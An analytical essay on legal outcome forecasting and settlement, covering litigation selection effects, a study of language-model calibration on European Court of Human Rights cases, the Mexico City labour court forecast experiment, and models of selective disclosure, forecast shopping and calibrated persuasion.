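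A model can learn how courts rule only from the cases courts decide, and those cases are not typical of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gave the classic account of this selection effect. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains that in Priest and Klein's account, all disputes lie on a line, ordered by how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case on one side of it and loses the rest. Neither party knows exactly where its case lies, so each estimates the position with some error.

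Suppose the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defendant than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations on the losing side, the plaintiff puts that chance at about 2% and the defendant at about 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. With the stakes and costs of the supplier's lawsuit, the parties go to trial when they disagree by more than 30 points. The close case would go to trial and the weak one would settle, even though the parties' estimates are one standard deviation apart in both.

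If the parties estimate very accurately, only cases very close to the legal standard go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the standard is. This 50% prediction made the article famous, but it requires both sides to have equal amounts at stake, and Klerman and Lee find only modest evidence for it. Other models of bargaining predict different win rates. If defendants know more than plaintiffs, those who know they are liable tend to settle, so the defendants who go to trial tend to win.

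The evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones is much better. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, in which experts reviewed the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman also studied thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time ignored settlements in private prosecutions and took jury verdicts anyway. The rates of guilty verdicts in settled and unsettled cases differed by a factor of more than two. By contrast, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York had nearly the same average and distribution. Selection may have been slight there, although the paper shows that standard models with selection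 could also produce this pattern.

The malpractice figures show how selection can make a forecast accurate for trials but wrong for claims as a whole. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims that look alike on paper involve an error. At those rates, 60 of the claims with an error and 92 of those without one would go to trial. If the courts decided them all correctly, plaintiffs would win 60 of 152 trials, or 39%. A model trained on these trials would forecast 39% and would appear perfectly calibrated when tested on other trials, but plaintiffs would win 60% if every claim went to court. With $100,000 at stake and equal legal costs on both sides, parties who bargained from the model's forecast would settle for $39,000 instead of $60,000.

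Lera and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping settled cases in their data and treating settlement as a separate outcome. They still can't observe how a court would have decided those cases. They also miss many settlements, because parties often settle privately and the court file shows only a dismissal, which the study counts as a loss for the plaintiff. In their data, 34% of cases settled, plaintiffs won 22% and plaintiffs lost 44%. An earlier study of two federal districts put the settlement rate at about two-thirds. If that rate applied here and all the missing settlements were among the losses, real losses would make up only 11% of cases, and plaintiffs would have won two-thirds of the cases that didn't settle, rather than the one-third in the data. The true figure may well lie in between, since state courts handle many routine claims that nobody contests. Even so, a defendant who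 sees a 95% chance of a "plaintiff loss" may still end up paying a settlement.

### Testing the selection effect with forecasts

Most researchers have tested Priest and Klein's 50% prediction by counting how often plaintiffs win. Stiglitz points out that a 50% win rate could also come from a mixture of sure winners and sure losers, whereas Priest and Klein expected close cases. He looked instead at the probabilities his Supreme Court model gave before each ruling. Most were a little above 50%, with an average of 65% for reversal, and hardly any case looked like a sure loser. He takes this as broad support for the theory, and attributes the lean towards reversal to the justices' habit of taking cases they want to overturn.

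This is weak evidence. It covers only 56 cases, and the justices chose which ones to hear, so the pattern reflects their choices as well as the parties'. The model's forecasts also seemed too close to 50% that term, which would make many cases look like close calls when they weren't.

When Lera and colleagues sorted their test documents by entropy, the share that came from settled cases followed an inverted U. It was about a quarter among the most predictable documents, more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third among the least predictable. The drop among the least predictable documents fits Priest and Klein's theory, because parties to a very uncertain case are more likely to disagree about it. But the theory doesn't explain the low share among the most predictable documents, since parties to a clear case should have little to disagree about. Lera and colleagues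 suggest that many clear cases end without a real contest because a defendant with no defence fails to respond or a judge dismisses a plainly weak claim.

Lera and colleagues also warn that part of the curve follows from how they measure uncertainty. Their entropy formula includes settlement as an outcome, alongside winning and losing. When the model is nearly certain of an outcome, it is usually a win or a loss, so few of those cases settle. When the model is as uncertain as possible, it gives each outcome a probability of one-third, so if it is calibrated, about a third of those cases will settle however the parties bargain. A better test would measure only the uncertainty between winning and losing, which they leave to later work.

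### How combining evidence can ruin calibration

Some developers propose to improve legal forecasts by having a language model score each piece of evidence and then combining the scores with formulas that account for uncertainty. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, August 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 decided cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated people's rights. Saka works at JudicialMind, a legal AI company. The facts came from the Court's own judgments, so the task was easier than forecasting a pending case.

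To test language models, Saka drew 200 of the cases, half with a violation and half without. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts, gave an overall probability of a violation and scored each paragraph from 0 to 1. The overall probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.16 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT. When Saka used the formulas to combine the paragraph scores, the error rose to 0.46 for both models. The combined forecasts were also no better than the overall probabilities at ranking cases by how likely a violation was.

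Most of the damage seems to come from a formula based on Bayes' rule. It starts from the share of cases in the training data in which the Court found a violation, about 90%, which makes the odds 8.8 to 1. It then treats each paragraph as new evidence and asks whether the paragraph's score is higher or lower than that starting point. For K paragraphs with scores p₁ to p_K, the formula simplifies to

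final odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × p_K/(1 − p_K)] / 8.8^(K−1)

A score of 0.7 was meant to suggest a violation, but because it is below 0.9, the formula counts it as evidence against one. It also treats the paragraphs as independent, so these small errors multiply. In one case the Court had found a violation, and Claude's nine scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.97. Their simple average was 0.79, while the formula gave a probability of just 0.12. Cases often have 20 or more paragraphs, and the formula can then push nearly every forecast to zero. In a sample where half the cases are violations, a forecaster that always says almost 0% is off by nearly 50 points, which is close to the error that Saka measured. (Saka's paper at one point describes the pull as being towards a violation, but the worked example goes the other way.)

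Averaging the paragraph scores avoided the problem, with an error of 0.16 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT. But the sample was artificially balanced, whereas violations are far more common in the Court's real caseload, so none of these figures shows how well calibrated the forecasts would be there.

### Which disputes have trustworthy probabilities

The best candidates for forecasting are cases that closely resemble many earlier ones from the same courts. In Lera and colleagues' data, tort cases (claims for injury or other harm, such as car accidents) were the most predictable, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least. State court cases were more predictable than federal ones, and cases between individuals were more predictable than cases between companies. A model that forecasts well in one place may do worse in another. When Lera and colleagues trained the model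 on some states and tested it on others, its accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

Even in favourable areas, the evidence mainly supports forecasts near 0% or 100%. Saka found something similar after tuning a system to decide only its highest-confidence cases and pass the rest to a human. With a target of 95% accuracy, the system decided 14% of cases and got 97% of those right. Always forecasting a violation would have been right in 90% of all the cases, which makes the 97% less impressive. For the rare cases without a violation, the system's errors exceeded the promised limit in 46% of the test runs. JudicialMind may also have a commercial interest in showing that software can safely decide some cases alone, so this result needs independent confirmation more than the calibration failure does.

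The most reliable forecasts may also be the least useful in negotiations. If Lera and colleagues are right that many clear cases go uncontested, a forecast above 90% will often concern a debtor who never answers the claim, which leaves nobody to bargain with. The supplier and the chain are in a contested contract dispute, so their forecast will probably fall somewhere in the middle. They could use it as a starting point for talks, but nobody has yet shown that outcomes forecast at 60% in such cases happen about 60% of the time.

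## One forecast given to both sides: the Mexico City labour court experiment

The supplier and the chain would have less to argue about if they got their forecast from the same neutral source. Woodruff, Sadka and Seira (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested this on ongoing lawsuits in Mexico City. They built a machine-learning model to predict how dismissal cases end, gave its forecasts to randomly chosen litigants, and followed many of the cases for three and a half years.

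### What workers and employers expected

Mexico has no unemployment insurance. Employers must instead pay most dismissed workers at least 90 days' wages, and a worker who doesn't get the money can sue. The Mexico City labour court received more than 35,000 cases a year, nearly all of this kind, and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% settled, compared with 80% of similar disputes in the United States and 90% in Sweden. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from the Oxford research centre CSAE, Sadka says that in theory most of these cases should settle early, because the sums are modest and the law is not complicated.

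Workers collected money in only 24% of the cases that a judge decided. Some workers had been paid in cash and couldn't prove their wages. Others had signed an undated letter of resignation when they were hired, which the employer later produced in court. Even when a worker won, the employer might have moved its assets out of reach. Private lawyers charged about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. After these fees, around 40% of the cases they filed left the worker worse off than if they hadn't sued.

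The litigants expected much better. In the first phase of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while the employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least one side was too hopeful. The lawyers' figure implies a 32% chance for the workers, 47 percentage points below the workers' own estimate. In the supplier's lawsuit, a gap of 30 points would be enough to rule out a settlement.

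The model gave the workers a 41% chance. Comparing their own estimates with this figure may exaggerate their overconfidence, because the data recorded what past workers had collected, not what the judge had awarded. A worker who won but was never paid therefore probably counts as a loss in the model.

In the second phase the probabilities were closer, at 80% for workers and 40% for employers' lawyers. But workers also expected awards more than twice as large as the employers' lawyers did, and both disagreements matter in a negotiation because they affect how much each side thinks the case is worth. An employer who sees a 60% chance of paying 100 values the case at 60, while a worker who sees an 80% chance of receiving 200 values it at 160.

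Many workers also knew little about their rights or even their own claims. Only 27% knew that they were legally entitled to 90 days' wages. Between 20% and 50% were wrong about whether their lawsuit included any given item, such as overtime or reinstatement.

### How the experiment worked

The model for the first phase used 2,158 concluded cases from one division of the court. For the later phases, Woodruff and his colleagues used 5,005 cases from five divisions. The model's inputs came from the worker's initial filing and included wage, hours, length of service, industry, the type of lawyer and the items claimed. The researchers tried several statistical methods and kept those whose predictions correlated best with the outcomes of cases held back for testing. Correlation measures resolution but is a poor test of calibration, because it would stay the same if the model halved every probability.

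The first phase ran from March to May 2016. Each night the court sent the researchers a list of the next day's hearings, and they randomly chose which eligible cases would receive a forecast. The next morning they surveyed the parties before anyone knew which group a case was in. Parties in the forecast group then received a single page showing the worker's minimum legal entitlement, the probability of each of five possible endings, the amount the worker could expect from each, and the chance that the case would still be open after three years. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the numbers and stressed that they were averages from past cases. The parties could then delay their hearing for a few minutes to negotiate with a court conciliator's help.

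Both sides got the same sheet only in the first phase. The second phase covered first hearings in five divisions. The researchers randomised by day and changed the sheets on the advice of the court's conciliators. Both sides now saw the expected settlement, but the worker also saw how often workers collected nothing, while the employer also saw how much workers collected on average when they won. Each figure was an honest estimate, but following the conciliators' advice, the researchers showed each side the one most likely to worry it.

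The third phase involved dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet hired a lawyer. The researchers again assigned forecasts by day, giving them to some workers and not others, and gave the employers nothing.

| Phase | Sample | Who received the forecast | Settled without a forecast | Change with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 cases | Everyone at the hearing, same sheet | 6% on the day | +5 points |
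| 2 | 1,096 cases | Everyone at the hearing, different sheets | 16% on the day | +4 points |
| 3 | 1,929 workers | The worker only | 39% within two months | +6 points |

The researchers gave some litigants a leaflet in a similar format that advertised the court's free conciliation service but contained no forecast. They did this to check whether a forecast sheet might raise settlements just by reminding people that they can settle. The leaflet had no effect on settlements.

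### More settlements when the worker was there

In the first phase, the settlement rate rose from 6% to about 11%. The journal version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), reports that forecasts nearly double settlement rates, based on this rise. The 2020 revision of the working paper put the increase at 75%. In the second phase the rate rose by only about a quarter, and chance could explain that increase.

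The effect behind these averages depended on whether the worker attended the hearing. When the worker was there, 23% of cases settled on the day without a forecast and about 38% with one. When only the lawyer came, the forecast made almost no difference. Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases, and employers hardly any, so a forecast meant for both sides usually went to two lawyers.

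Workers who attend may already want to settle. That would explain why their cases settle more often, but not why a randomly assigned forecast increases settlement so much when they are present. The court assigned hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings of the day. When the researchers used these differences in attendance to correct for workers' choice to attend, the forecast's extra effect in cases where the worker was present barely changed.

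The researchers checked the court's records again about 42 months later, when nearly 90% of the cases had ended. If the forecast had only sped up settlements that would have happened anyway, the control group would have caught up. Among cases where the worker had been present, the forecast raised the settlement rate by 15 percentage points on the day and 9 points after 42 months, and a gap as large as 9 points would arise by chance about one time in six. These estimates are less firm than Seira's statement in the podcast that the effect stayed constant. The long-run evidence is somewhat stronger for workers with private lawyers, for whom the effect was 15 points.

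The effect on the court's whole caseload is even less certain. After 42 months, 48% of all cases with a forecast had settled, against 41% of the rest. But the second phase gave forecasts to 70% of its cases and the first to only half, so the raw comparison mixes the effect of the forecast with differences between the phases. The estimates that adjust for the court's divisions are a gain of 8.7 points with the worker present and a loss of 2.2 points without. Weighted by attendance, that gives

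0.18 × 8.7 − 0.82 × 2.2 ≈ −0.2

or roughly no change overall. A court that hands such forecasts mainly to lawyers should not expect its backlog to shrink much.

### Forecasts that stop at the lawyer

Woodruff and colleagues conclude that private lawyers didn't tell absent clients about the forecast. If the lawyers had told them after the hearing, some of those clients would presumably have settled later. But where the worker was absent, the forecast doesn't seem to have increased later settlement, and the long-run estimate is precise enough to make a gain of more than two or three percentage points unlikely.

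Lawyers had a financial reason to do this even though they shared in the winnings. Suppose an employer offers 10,000 pesos now, and the alternative is a 40% chance of 60,000 in three years. The median worker in the survey discounted future money at 50% a year, which makes the trial worth about 7,100 today. After the lawyer's 30%, the worker gets 7,000 by settling and the equivalent of 5,000 by waiting. A lawyer who discounts at 10% a year values the trial at about 18,000, so the 30% share is worth 3,000 now or 5,400 later. The worker should take the offer, but the lawyer would rather wait. Risk widens this difference, because the typical lawyer in the survey had more than 30 cases running at once and could absorb some losses, whereas the worker had only one case.

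The filing fee also gave lawyers a reason to take weak cases and keep clients hopeful, because they earned it whether or not the case succeeded. Private lawyers claimed 86% more than public ones in comparable cases but recovered no more.

Nobody observed what lawyers told their clients, so their motive may not have been financial. Workers' lawyers were as overconfident as the workers themselves, and some may not have mentioned the forecast because they honestly thought it was wrong. Others may have mentioned it briefly, without persuading the client. The forecast had no measurable effect for workers with public lawyers, who earned a fixed salary and so had less to gain from delay. This fits the financial explanation, but there were only 132 such cases.

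In all these explanations, the obstacle to settlement lies within one side of the dispute. The settlement formula treats each party as a single person with a single belief, but here the person who would receive the money and the person who bargained had different information and interests. The same could happen to the supplier if its lawyer reads the AI system's report and passes on only a summary. Mexico's lawmakers took the point seriously. Sadka presented early results to the group that drafted the 2019 labour law, which makes the parties meet a conciliator before the worker can sue.

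### Whether the forecast changed beliefs

The forecast was supposed to work by making people more realistic. In the third phase, workers' average estimate fell by six points from 89% after they saw the forecast, and only 30% of them lowered their estimate at all. More of these workers settled even though they were still far too optimistic. The researchers also tried asking the control group twice, but stopped because people were annoyed to hear the same question again with no new information.

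A small average change can matter if many disputes are close to the point where a deal becomes possible. The sheets also contained other information, such as how long a case would take, which could make a worker more willing to settle without changing their estimate of the odds. Litigants don't seem to have simply adopted the suggested figure. Among cases that settled, 29% of those with a forecast settled within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those without.

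Asking people to meet with a conciliator worked about as well as giving them the forecast. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, a development economics site, describes another group in the first phase that was asked to do this before their hearing. Their same-day settlement rate also rose by five percentage points, and again only when the worker was present. The forecast's advantage may therefore be mostly that it saves time, since printing and explaining a sheet takes about five minutes.

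### Who gained from the extra settlements

More settlements could be bad for workers, who may be giving up valuable claims, so the researchers compared the total amounts workers were awarded, after legal fees and discounted to the date of filing. The forecast had no detectable effect on the average amount, but it made very low and very high payouts less common. On a scale that gives small sums more weight, workers who had been present for the forecast did better.

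One apparent reason is that some workers who would have lost in court accepted a modest payment instead, while a few may have given up a large award. Rulings that gave the worker nothing fell from 27% of cases to 20%, though this raw comparison also mixes the two phases. The calculation also counts every judgment at its full value, although workers often collect less or nothing, so it probably understates the benefit of settling.

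In the third phase, workers who received a forecast were about 7% less likely to report two months later that they lacked money for food or basic services, but they were not measurably happier. Part of the workers' gain may have been paid by employers who settled cases they would have won, though these employers avoided further legal costs.

### Reading the same file from opposite sides

Laboratory experiments help explain why the two sides started so far apart. McAdams (1998) reviews a series begun by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real road accident case and made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately predicted what a judge would award, and the pair then had half an hour to settle. On average, the plaintiffs predicted $14,527 more than the defendants, although both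 sides knew they had read the same file. The judge's actual figure was $30,560.

In a follow-up, some students learned their role only after reading the documents. They showed no such gap, and 94% of their pairs settled, compared with 72% when students knew their role from the start. People evidently interpret evidence in favour of their own side, a bias that *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes to selective evaluation of information. The follow-up implies that giving both sides more documents could even widen the gap.

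A probability leaves less room for selective reading than 27 pages of testimony. But litigants can still decide that the average doesn't apply to them, as most of the workers in the third phase seem to have done. Those workers put their chances at 89% before they had spoken to a lawyer. A court can't copy the follow-up experiment by handing out forecasts before people take sides, because dismissed workers know which side they are on from the first day.

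A simpler remedy worked well in the laboratory. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65%. Telling people about the bias had failed in earlier tests, because they expected their opponent to have it and thought they were immune. The remedy may not carry over to practice. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had working lawyers list reasons they might fail, the lawyers stayed just as overconfident.

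The same experiment shows the limits of the settlement formula. In the pairs that failed to settle, the two sides' forecasts were $41,800 apart on average. Failing to settle cost each pair about $50,000 in legal fees, so by the formula most of them should have reached a deal at the start. McAdams also describes two experiments in which higher legal costs did not make settlement more likely. In one of them, the gap between what each side thought *fair* predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their forecasts, and a shared forecast does not address a disagreement over fairness.

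In the laboratory test most like a neutral statistical forecast, Linda Stanley and Don Coursey decided each "trial" with a chip drawn at random from an urn, and let some pairs of bargainers sample more chips beforehand. The pairs with larger samples settled more often. A later study with a similarly abstract game did not confirm that better information leads to more settlements.

### What a forecast from the court leaves untested

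The Mexican litigants got their forecast from researchers working with the court. Neither side had paid for it, chosen it or been able to look for a better one. Litigants would presumably be more suspicious of a forecast supplied by their opponent, and a party that buys one privately can withhold it. The effect in Mexico City may therefore be larger than the effect of forecasts that parties obtain themselves.

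The experiment also didn't test whether the forecasts had to be accurate. No group received a deliberately poor forecast for comparison, and in the simple bargaining model even a wrong forecast leads to a settlement if both sides share it. There was some reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy, because the researchers had to build the forecasting model without the 29% of lawsuits filed in 2011 and 2012 that were still open. However, the open cases seemed similar to the finished ones in their recorded characteristics.

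Even an accurate forecast would have passed on the unfairness of the old system. Past workers had received about half the legal minimum on average, partly because employers paid them off the books or hid assets. The model was trained on those payments, so it predicted similarly low payments for new workers. Woodruff and colleagues defend this as honest information about how the court really worked, and compare it to telling parents what state schools achieve as they are. The first-phase sheet also showed the legal minimum, so workers could see how far practice fell short of the law. But if workers settle for low amounts because the forecast is low, and the next model is trained on those settlements, its forecasts will be low too, even if the courts have meanwhile become better at making employers pay.

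Wider use of the forecasts could also change what lawyers write. The model took its inputs from filings that lawyers had drafted before anyone knew a forecast would depend on them. Lawyers who knew this could choose their claims to raise the prediction. The researchers also point out that more dismissed workers might sue if settling became quicker and easier.

Niblett (2025), a co-founder of Blue J, asks in the talk *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* how settlements would change if judges also used predictive software. In Mexico City, the judges ruled without the forecast. If a judge consulted it, a worker who rejected the predicted amount would face a judge who had seen the same number, so the forecast would influence the negotiation more.

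No published trial yet seems to have given both sides of a real dispute the same probability from a language model. In the closest recent work, AI systems do other jobs. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people playing sellers argued with an AI buyer about a refund and bad reviews, while a language model watched for deadlocks and misunderstandings and could step in as a neutral mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) replaced the people with simulated parties, which settled less often when they bargained competitively. More rounds of talks helped only slightly. A bargaining experiment registered as *Online Dispute Resolution* has an algorithm propose new bids after the parties reach an impasse. By July or August 2026, its researchers had found no significant difference in people's own bids when they had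 this help, and had added a version that corrects the bids more aggressively.

Lawyers can also be a barrier to the use of forecasts. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted sentences in criminal cases. They call the experiment a failure in some regards, and argue that the legal world may adopt such tools more slowly than many people expect. Lawyers' fees may have kept forecasts from workers in Mexico City, but they can't have been the barrier for public defenders, who don't take a share of any award.

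## A forecast held by one side, which chooses what to show

In Mexico City, the researchers decided who saw the forecast. A litigant who buys a forecast privately can instead choose to show it to the opponent only when doing so helps. This *selective disclosure* works poorly if the opponent knows that the forecast exists and can guess why the litigant is withholding it.

### What silence gives away

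Gans starts with an extreme case, a forecast that is always right. An independent company sells it at a posted price, and the buyer can prove to the other side that the report is genuine. Suppose the claim is for 100 (in thousands of dollars again), and both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60%. A trial would cost the plaintiff 10 and the defendant 20. Without a forecast they settle at 65, which is the expected judgment of 60 plus 5 because a trial would cost the defendant more.

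Now suppose the plaintiff buys the forecast and the defendant knows it. If the forecast is a win, the plaintiff shows it. A trial would then bring the plaintiff 90 and cost the defendant 120, so they settle halfway, at 105. If the forecast is a loss, the plaintiff hides it. But the defendant knows that the plaintiff would have shown a win, so it concludes that the forecast is a loss and refuses to pay. The plaintiff won't spend 10 on a trial it is sure to lose, so it gets nothing.

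On average the plaintiff can expect 0.6 × 105 = 63, which is 2 less than it would get without the forecast. It would therefore refuse the forecast even as a gift. The defendant can use the same product in reverse, showing a forecast that the plaintiff will lose and hiding a forecast that the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff draws the same kind of inference from silence, so the payment is again either 105 or nothing. The defendant expects to pay 63 instead of 65, which makes the forecast worth 2 to it. In general, the values to the defendant and the plaintiff are

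vD = (1 − p) × ½(cD − cP) and vP = −vD

The 2 comes from the 40% of cases that the plaintiff would lose. Without a forecast, the threat of an expensive trial earns the plaintiff an extra 5 in every case. Once both sides know that the plaintiff would lose, it can't credibly threaten to go to trial, so it no longer gets the extra 5 in those cases.

One side's gain from the forecast is the other's loss, so the fee leaves the two sides worse off in total. If the forecast costs 1, the defendant could buy it and expect to pay 64 including the fee, while the plaintiff would expect to receive 63. Both do better by settling immediately at 63.5. Nobody buys the forecast, but the plaintiff still gets 1.5 less than if the product had never existed. Gans concludes that no company could make money selling forecasts case by case to parties who agree about the odds.

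### Why two optimists would pay

The result changes when the parties disagree. Suppose the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 80% and the defendant puts it at 40%. The plaintiff will accept no less than 70 and the defendant will pay no more than 60, so without a forecast they go to trial.

With a perfect forecast, the two sides would settle at 105 or the plaintiff would drop the case. The plaintiff expects to receive 0.8 × 105 = 84 this way, compared with 70 from a trial, so it would pay up to 14 for the forecast. The defendant expects to pay 0.4 × 105 = 42, compared with 60 at trial, so it would pay up to 18.

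The two sides don't settle early to save the fee, because each expects the forecast to favor its side. If the forecast costs 16 and the defendant is about to buy it, the defendant expects to spend 58 in total and the plaintiff expects to receive 84, so no payment could satisfy both. The defendant therefore buys the forecast, one side finds it worse than expected, and the case ends without a trial.

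At any price between 14 and 18, only the defendant would buy. Below 14, each side wants the forecast but would rather the other paid for it, since both will learn the result either way. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that the forecast is worth more than twice as much to one party as to the other, which is not true here. He leaves the general case and joint purchases by the parties for later work.

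The forecast's value also depends on who pays the legal costs. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the same reasoning makes the forecast worth 18 to the plaintiff and 6 to the defendant. Gans states that both parties would pay less for the forecast under this rule when the case would otherwise go to trial, but by his formulas this plaintiff would pay more.

### Imperfect forecasts, secret purchases and subscriptions

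No real forecast of a lawsuit is always right. Suppose both sides again start at 60%, and the forecast will be either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The plaintiff would still go to trial at 30%, so the parties settle at 95 or 35. The average is 65, which is what they would have agreed without the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing to either side. The gain and loss of 2 in the perfect case came entirely from the plaintiff dropping hopeless claims.

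Staying silent can still reveal an imperfect forecast. Suppose the defendant knows that the plaintiff holds a genuine forecast, equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. If the defendant took silence to mean the average of 50%, a plaintiff with 60% or 80% would show its forecast. Silence would then mean 20% or 40%, an average of 30%, so a plaintiff with 40% would show its forecast too. Only a plaintiff with 20% has nothing to gain by showing it, so the defendant can infer that a silent plaintiff's forecast is 20%.

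Gans expects his main results to hold for imperfect forecasts, though with lower demand. That seems too hopeful when the parties start far apart. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 80%, the defendant puts it at 40%, and the software predicts the right winner three times out of four. If it predicts a win for the plaintiff, Bayes' rule moves their estimates to 92% and 67%. The gap is now 26 points, below the 30 at which these parties stop settling, so they settle. If it predicts a win for the defendant, the estimates fall to 57% and 18%. The gap is still 39 points, and they go to trial after paying for a forecast. For the parties to settle in both cases, the software would have to be right at least six times out of seven, or about 86% of the time. Stiglitz's model was right 82% of the time on Supreme Court cases.

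The inference from silence also depends on both sides knowing about the purchase. Gans justifies this by assuming that each side knows the other's costs and beliefs, and so can calculate whether the other would buy at the posted price. In practice, a party can buy in secret. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a 60% chance of winning, and half of them secretly buy a perfect forecast. Of those 50, 30 learn they will win and show the forecast, and 20 learn they will lose and hide it. The defendants then face 70 silent plaintiffs, 50 of whom have no forecast.

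If defendants refuse to pay silent plaintiffs, the 20 who know they would lose give up, and the 50 without a forecast go to trial at an expected cost to the defendants of 80 each. That averages about 57 per silent plaintiff. Plaintiffs without a forecast will accept 50 or more, so both sides can agree on a payment between 50 and 57, which also goes to the plaintiffs who know they would lose.

If 80 of the 100 plaintiffs buy a forecast, 32 of them hide bad news and only 20 plaintiffs have no forecast. Refusing to settle now costs the defendants an average of about 31 per silent plaintiff, so they won't offer the 50 that a plaintiff without a forecast needs, and those plaintiffs go to trial. Secret forecasts can therefore hurt plaintiffs who never bought one, because they can't prove that they aren't hiding a bad one.

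Subscriptions bring back some of the transparency. Gans argues that forecasting companies will sell them because they avoid the problem of clients settling to save the fee. A law firm subscribes before it knows which side of a dispute it will be on, and legal AI companies mostly sell their products this way. Once a firm subscribes, another forecast costs it almost nothing, so an opponent can safely assume that it has one, and the firm's silence should be more revealing. But the firm can also get twenty forecasts and choose which to show.

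### Forecast shopping

A side that shows its opponent one forecast may have chosen the most favourable of several. Suppose the supplier's true chance of winning is 50%, and it obtains independent forecasts that are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of five will be about 62% on average. The table shows how this average rises with the number of forecasts, and how much it adds to the settlement if the chain initially put the supplier's chance at 50% and accepts the forecast it is shown.

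| Forecasts obtained | Average of the highest | Added to the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $0 |
| 2 | 56% | $2,800 |
| 5 | 62% | $5,800 |
| 10 | 65% | $7,700 |
| 20 | 69% | $9,300 |

Each of these forecasts could come from an honest, unbiased system, and the supplier could prove that each is genuine. The supplier misleads the chain only by leaving out the other forecasts.

The five forecasts together are better evidence than any one of them, because their average has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 10 for a single forecast. By showing only the highest, the supplier provides worse evidence than a single honest forecast would.

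If the chain knew that the supplier had shown it the highest of five forecasts, it could subtract 12 points. But if it only suspects this, it can't tell the highest of five from a single forecast that happened to be 62%, so it will subtract the same amount in either case. If each side gets ten forecasts, shows the most favorable one and comes to believe it, the supplier will put its own chance of winning at about 65%, and the chain will put the supplier's chance at about 35%. The gap of 31 points is just enough to prevent a settlement in their case.

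Real forecasts are less independent than this, because AI models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. If all five forecasts share three-quarters of their variance, the highest will average only about 56%. The supplier can widen the spread again by rewording the question or leaving out an awkward email, which also shifts the average in its favour.

The two sides can prevent shopping for a favorable forecast by agreeing on the system and the description of the case before either asks for a forecast. A vendor could also print on each report how many times the customer had run the case, although that would not reveal forecasts from other vendors.

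### Calibrated forecasts that still mislead

A law firm that handles hundreds of similar claims can build a public record of its forecasts, which opponents could check for calibration. This makes exaggeration risky, but Jain and Perchet (2024) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that a forecaster can pass such a test and still manipulate its audience.

Suppose the firm has 100 cases. In 50 of them the client has an 80% chance of winning, and in the other 50 a 20% chance. The firm can tell the strong cases from the weak ones, but its opponents can't, and they pay whenever the firm's forecast is 60% or higher. If the firm reports honestly, it gets paid only in the 50 strong cases.

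The firm can do better by giving 60% to all 50 strong cases and to 25 of the weak ones. If all 75 went to court, the clients would win 40 of the strong cases and 5 of the weak ones, which is exactly 60%. The firm gives the other 25 weak cases an honest forecast of 20%. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and it gets paid in 75 cases instead of 50.

The firm cannot push this any further. Calibration requires its forecasts to average 50%, the true average for all the cases, and none can be below 20%. If a share w of the cases gets 60% or more, then

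0.6w + 0.2(1 − w) ≤ 0.5

so w can be at most 0.75. Jain and Perchet show that the general rule has the same form. A calibrated forecaster can blend cases with different true chances into one forecast, provided that the forecast equals their average. It can't do the opposite and make its forecasts more extreme than the truth. In their weather example, the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%. A forecaster who reports 60% and 40% can pass the test, while one who reports 100% and 0% fails.

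The opponents lose the whole benefit of the forecasts, yet they have no cause to complain about the firm's calibration. If they are indifferent between paying and fighting at 60%, paying at a true 60% gains them nothing. Honest forecasts would have let them pay in the strong cases and fight the weak ones.

The blending does worsen the Brier score, from 0.16 for the honest forecasts to 0.22. Giving every case 50% would score 0.25. But an opponent who doesn't know that 0.16 was possible could conclude from the 0.22 that the cases were hard to predict. A more direct check is to split the 60% cases by a visible feature, such as whether there is a signed contract. If the clients win 80% of one group and 20% of the other, the firm has blended them.

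The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the forecaster knows the true chances, the audience knows nothing except the track record, and the penalty for failing the test is too large to risk. Real opponents know things about their own case, and one who recognises a weak claim will not pay just because the forecast is 60%. Jain and Perchet also assume that everyone eventually sees every outcome. In the law firm example, the 75 opponents who pay never go to court, so nobody finds out whether the clients would have won. The firm could therefore exaggerate well beyond what calibration allows before anyone noticed.

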